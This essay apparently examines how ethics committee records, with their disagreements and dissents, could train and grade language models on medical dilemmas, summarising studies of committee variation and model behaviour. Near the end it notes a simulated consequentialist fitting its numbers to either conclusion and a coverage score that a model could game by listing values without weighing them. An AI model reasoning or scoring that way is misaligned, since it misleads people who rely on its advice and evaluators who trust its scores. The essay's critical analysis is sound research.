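Notes on individual patients can at least show whether people agreed. *Clinical Ethics Consultation in Neurology* covers 27 consultations, and in 21 of them everyone involved accepted the advice. The advice favoured carrying out or continuing treatment in 13 of those 21, favoured limiting it in seven, and set out what to do under different prognoses in one.

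Most hospital notes stay confidential because they describe a patient's illness and often the family's quarrels. Removing names may not be enough, since unusual cases are easy to recognise and are often the ones worth learning from. Fear of lawsuits is another reason for confidentiality. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan told American Medical News that doctors are wary of committees that work under the hospital's risk managers. New York's law keeps committee records confidential, with few exceptions.

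The public material is more polished. Casebooks and journals publish cases, usually with the details changed, along with commentary by experts. The experts may disagree, but they write separately, so readers rarely see anyone change their mind. National councils publish longer arguments. In 2002 the US President's Council on Bioethics split 10–7 over cloning embryos for research. The majority wanted a four-year moratorium, and the minority wanted regulation. The council's report gave both sides' reasons and included personal statements by members.

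Research committees could publish more than hospital committees, because they discuss study plans rather than individual patients. *Clarifying how to deploy the public interest criterion in consent waivers* recommends compiling summaries of decided cases to serve as precedents, which a body that advises on the use of medical records in England and Wales has done. In a survey described in *Ethics review of multi-centre trials in India*, 82% of committee members thought a committee that approves a trial should send extracts of its decision to the committees at other sites.

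### A discussion and a recommendation

Recordings show most clearly how a discussion differs from the advice it produces. For *What is happening during case deliberations in clinical ethics committees?*, Pedersen, Akre and Førde recorded nine Norwegian hospital committees discussing the same written case. In the case, a 55-year-old man with lung cancer has a few weeks to live. He wants the staff to try to resuscitate him if his heart stops, but the doctors think this would probably be futile and could break his ribs, which the cancer has weakened.

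Many members initially saw no reason to refuse him. Then members with clinical experience explained that he might end up unconscious on a ventilator, and the discussion turned to dignity, resources and what doctors can reasonably be asked to do. Two committees found a possible compromise in leaving out chest compressions but allowing defibrillation, breathing support and drugs.

A written recommendation would make the compromise look like a technical instruction. It would omit the members' first opinion and the fact that changed it, which are the most useful details for training a model to weigh such cases. But the full discussions jumped from topic to topic, and members sometimes answered legal questions wrongly. An editor would have to correct the legal errors while keeping the changes of mind.

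### What a useful record would hold

Suppose a 70-year-old man with diabetes has gangrene in his foot. His surgeons think he has an 80% chance of surviving the year if they amputate and a 20% chance if they don't. He refuses, because he nursed his brother after the same operation and would rather die at home. He agreed to surgery one night during a fever but changed his mind in the morning. His daughter wants the surgeons to go ahead.

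In many countries an adult who understands the choice may refuse even life-saving treatment. The committee's main questions are therefore whether the patient understands his choice and how hard the staff should try to persuade him. A typical recommendation might be a single sentence advising staff to respect the refusal and offer palliative care. A more useful record would look like this.

| Consideration | Weight in this case | What would have changed the advice |
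|---|---|---|
| He refuses the operation | Decisive, because he explained the risk correctly on three different days | Being unable to explain it after the fever had passed |
| Surgery would raise his chance of survival by 60 points | A strong reason to keep offering it, but not to force it on him | A smaller operation that he would accept |
| He agreed during the fever | Almost none, because he thought the surgeons only meant to clean the wound | Agreeing again with a clear head |
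| His daughter thinks he is depressed | Enough to get a psychiatrist's opinion first | A finding that depression had impaired his ability to decide |

The record would also list who disagreed. Perhaps a rehabilitation nurse thought the patient was picturing his brother's life instead of his own, and wanted him to meet someone who walks well on an artificial leg before the committee gave any advice.

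A model trained only on the one-sentence recommendation might learn to respect every refusal, even one from a delirious patient. The last column of the table prevents this. It also supplies test cases, because a developer can change one fact, such as the psychiatrist's finding, and already know how the committee thinks the advice should change.

Committees could produce such records with little extra work. Førde and Pedersen's *CME model* (2011), a one-page guide to discussing a case, has steps for the ethical problem, the facts, the people involved, the values and laws, the possible solutions, and the conclusion and follow-up. It has no separate step for dissent or for what would change the conclusion, so committees would need to add those.

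### The same case before several committees

The Norwegian committees reached different conclusions about the man with lung cancer. One thought resuscitation would be futile and staff should not attempt it, while another would have allowed defibrillation only. Pedersen and colleagues don't give a rate of disagreement, but studies of research committees do.

For *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial* (2016), Gale, Hyde and Modi sent one trial to 12 UK committees whose members didn't know that others were reviewing it. Hospitals differ on whether to stop feeding premature babies during blood transfusions, and the trial would have compared the two practices. Babies would take part unless their parents opted out. Trace and Kolstoe analysed two other exercises, in which committees knew they were being compared. One concerned Chinese herbal medicine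 for urinary infections, and the other boxes meant to let newborns sleep safely beside their parents.

| Proposed study | Committees | Approval or provisional opinion | Rejection | Chance that two committees differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbal medicine | 15 | 9 | 6 | 51% |
| Sleep boxes | 20 | 15 | 5 | 39% |
| Feeding during transfusions | 12 | 9 | 3 | 41% |

The last column gives the chance that two committees picked at random reached different results. For example, fifteen committees make 105 pairs, and 54 of those pairs (9 × 6) contain one provisional opinion and one rejection.

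These rates are high, but the first two probably exaggerate the disagreement, because those committees couldn't question the researchers and a conversation might have turned some rejections into provisional opinions. The transfusion figures cover final decisions, and all but one of those committees decided after the researchers had answered their objections in writing. But only 27 of the 88 committees invited agreed to take part, and they may not be typical.

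The committees differed even more in what they chose to discuss. They raised 130 different points about the herbal medicine study, and more than half of the committees raised only eight of them. Trace and Kolstoe call such widely shared points "top themes" and score each committee by

top themes raised / all themes raised.

The average was 0.23 for herbal medicine, 0.35 for sleep boxes and 0.32 for the transfusion trial. The score penalizes thorough committees, since one that raised all eight shared points and 24 minor ones would get only 0.25. Still, a model trained on one committee's reasons would learn many concerns that most other committees didn't mention.

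### Noise, disagreement and mistakes

A developer's response to this variation should depend on its cause. Some of the variation is noise. Committees raised 37 different points about the herbal study's information sheets, and only four of those points came from more than a third of the committees. Whether a committee notices an unclear sentence may depend on who read the sheet most carefully. A developer can reduce this noise by combining several committees' reviews of the same study.

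Both sides of the dispute over opting out were reasonable. One committee that rejected the transfusion trial thought parents had to sign something to ensure they understood what they were agreeing to. The researchers replied that both feeding practices were already ordinary care, for which nobody asks parents' permission, and that an elaborate consent process might frighten parents away. It would be better to train a model on both arguments and the facts that matter to them, such as whether the trial adds any risk, than on an average of the two positions, which nobody holds.

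Kusterbeck reports that two of the professional guidance documents ethicists cite most often define "potentially inappropriate treatment" differently, so ethicists can use them to support opposite advice about ending life support.

Other variation comes from poor procedure. The herbal medicine committees disagreed about what counts as "storage" under the law on human tissue, which is a legal question rather than a moral one. Several Norwegian committees filled gaps in the case with different medical assumptions. One assumed that the patient's organs were still working, so resuscitation might help, while others assumed that he was close to death. Their advice differed partly for this reason. An editor should correct the legal mistakes and write the medical assumptions into the question.

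A soft label based on the votes would mix all of this together and would also be imprecise. If 9 of 12 committees approve a trial, the share of all similar committees that would approve it could plausibly be between about 47% and 91%.

A better way to separate the causes is to let the committees exchange information with the researchers and see what disagreement remains. Nine committees questioned the opt-out at first. One rejected the trial without corresponding with the researchers. Of the other eight, only two still rejected it after the researchers replied. The objections that remained are more likely to reflect values. Giving a committee the same case twice, some months apart, would measure noise directly, but none of these studies tried it.

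### How models decide medical dilemmas

Several studies have tested existing models on dilemmas like these, though none of them trained a model on committee records.

An early one is now mainly of historical interest. Bignotti and Camassa (2024), in *Legal Minds, Algorithmic Decisions*, asked GPT-4 for its position on 17 Italian Constitutional Court cases about issues such as surrogacy, embryo research and assisted suicide. They converted its arguments and those of the parties into vectors (lists of numbers) and measured the cosine distance between them,

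1 − **A**·**B** / (‖**A**‖ ‖**B**‖),

which is 0 when two vectors point the same way. Over five runs, GPT-4's average distance was 0.20–0.29 from the applicants, who were challenging a law, 0.39–0.43 from the Court, and 0.65–0.69 from the State, which was defending it. GPT-4 stayed close to the applicants even in cases they lost. Bignotti and Camassa conclude that it leaned towards progressive readings of the constitution. However, the case descriptions included the applicants' question, which may have pushed it in that direction. They also found that it often ignored competing values. When it discussed research on embryos, for instance, it didn't weigh the case for protecting them.

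Newer models mention both sides of a dilemma, but they rarely change their answer when asked again. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), Chandak, Alkin and colleagues wrote 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. Twenty-five physicians answered each dilemma once, and 12 models answered each one ten times. In 24 of the dilemmas, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. Yet the typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the dilemmas, and it was no less consistent on those that divided the physicians.

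Consistency becomes a problem when one model advises millions of patients, who would otherwise have seen doctors with different priorities. A single physician who faced the same dilemma ten times might also give the same answer each time, and the models differed from one another about as much as the physicians did.

Chandak and colleagues then estimated those priorities from the choices. They marked each option as promoting a value (+1), violating it (−1) or neither (0). The values were autonomy, the patient's benefit, avoiding harm, and justice. If *d* is the difference between the two options' marks on a value and *w* is the weight a decision-maker gives that value, then

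log-odds of choosing the first option = Σ *wd*.

In one dilemma, a doctor can hold a psychiatric patient against their will, which promotes benefit and avoids harm but violates autonomy and justice. Someone who often rejects options that violate autonomy will get a high weight for it. With the weights rescaled to add up to 100%, autonomy received 43.7% for the physicians as a group, but between 6% and 13% for GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. These four models might well have advised operating on the man with gangrene. The exact figures depend heavily on how the options are marked. When other physicians marked them again, only two of the 12 models kept the same ranking of the four values, though GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro remained the furthest from the physicians as a group.

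A developer could try to get more variety by simulating a committee. In *Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025), OpenAI's o3 played every member of two six-member panels, which had to allocate 32 ventilators among 58 patients. Four members sat on both panels. Both panels voted 4–2 for the same policy, which ranked patients by prognosis and settled ties by a lottery favouring health workers and people from deprived areas.

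| Member | Vote on the first panel | Vote on the second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Lottery for ties | Lottery for ties |
| Intensive-care nurse | Allow withdrawal for another patient | Lottery for ties |
| Consequentialist | Allow withdrawal for another patient | Lottery for ties |
| Virtue ethicist | Lottery for ties | Never withdraw for another patient |
| Catholic bioethicist | Lottery for ties | Not a member |
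| Care ethicist | Lottery for ties | Not a member |
| Deontologist | Not a member | Never withdraw for another patient |
| Legal arbiter | Not a member | Lottery for ties |

A training label that recorded only the 4–2 result would omit the fact that three of the four continuing members had switched positions (the paper's abstract says all four did). Zohny attributes the switches to the new members' arguments about duty and law. That is plausible, but each panel met only once and o3's answers vary from run to run, so some members might have switched without those arguments.

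On the first panel, the consequentialist calculated that moving ventilators between patients would save six to nine more people. On the second, it calculated that the resulting lawsuits, staff departures and loss of public trust would outweigh the lives saved. Both calculations look precise, but a model that can produce either one on demand may be fitting the numbers to the conclusion, which should worry anyone who wants to train on such debates.

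### Does it matter to a model who decides?

Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, gave 11 models 208 invented cases, each with two defensible options that served different values. When one option served justice, the models chose it 57–70% of the time. Most of those choices fell under "equal distribution", which the researchers define in terms of whether a very costly therapy is justified when it uses a disproportionate share of the budget. Choosing it may therefore often mean refusing one patient an expensive drug.

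Zhao and colleagues report that models favour justice when a committee decides and autonomy when the patient does. The odds that GPT models chose autonomy were 5.7 times as high in cases with an individual decision-maker as in committee cases. But the researchers compared different cases, rather than changing only who decided in the same case. Almost all the cases where justice was at stake were committee cases, and the "individual" group apparently includes single doctors as well as patients.

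Differences in which value is weighed against autonomy could produce a large gap between committee and individual cases even if the models ignored who was deciding. Suppose a model chooses autonomy 30% of the time when the alternative is justice and 60% of the time when the alternative is the patient's benefit. If justice is the alternative in 90% of committee cases, the model will choose autonomy in 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 60% = 33% of them. If justice is never the alternative in individual cases, the model will choose autonomy in 60% of those. The odds of choosing autonomy are then about three times as high in individual cases, only because the alternatives differ. Editing each case to change only the decision-maker would show how much of the reported effect the decision-maker causes.

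### Grading without a known answer

The simplest way to grade a model's ethical advice is by its agreement with a committee, but no single answer can match committees that disagree with each other. On the herbal medicine study, a model can score at most 60%, by always giving the majority's answer. Training data would usually contain only one committee's decision, so the model may lose marks for an answer that most committees would have given.

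Agreement among committees is still useful for ruling answers out. Presumably none of the Norwegian committees would have accepted lying to the man with lung cancer about his treatment. A grader could accept any answer within the range that competent committees defend and reject answers outside it, which fits the American society's idea of identifying acceptable options.

The alternative is to grade the process, by checking whether the model found the relevant facts, consulted the right people and answered the strongest objection. This can reward a good argument for a minority view. Chandak's team used a simple version, which they call coverage. For each dilemma it is

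½ × (share of the values favouring option 1 that the reply mentions + share of those favouring option 2 that it mentions).

In the psychiatric case, a reply that discussed benefit, harm and autonomy but not justice would score ½ × (1 + ½) = 0.75. The models averaged 0.86, although their decisions did not reflect how divided physicians were. A model can therefore score highly by listing values without using them in its decisions, and training on this score alone would probably teach it to list more values.

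A stronger test of process is whether the advice changes when the facts do. When Chandak's team reworded the dilemmas, three models changed fewer than 9% of their answers, but when the team reversed the parts that expressed the values, the models changed 23%. It is hard to say whether 23% is too low, because the considerations that weren't reversed may sometimes have justified the original answer. Records like the one for the man with gangrene would help, since the committee has already said which changes should matter. The developer could score the model on whether it responds to those changes and states the dissenting nurse's argument fairly, and use agreement with the committee only to reject answers that no committee would defend.

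People would still have to grade the explanations, and they may not agree. When eight physicians marked Chandak's dilemmas again, any two gave the same mark only 59% of the time. In 83% of the disagreements, one physician thought an option affected a value and the other thought it didn't. They disagreed much less often about whether the effect was good or bad. Graders are therefore likely to be more reliable at catching advice that is wrong about whether an option helps or harms a value than at deciding whether the advice left a value out.
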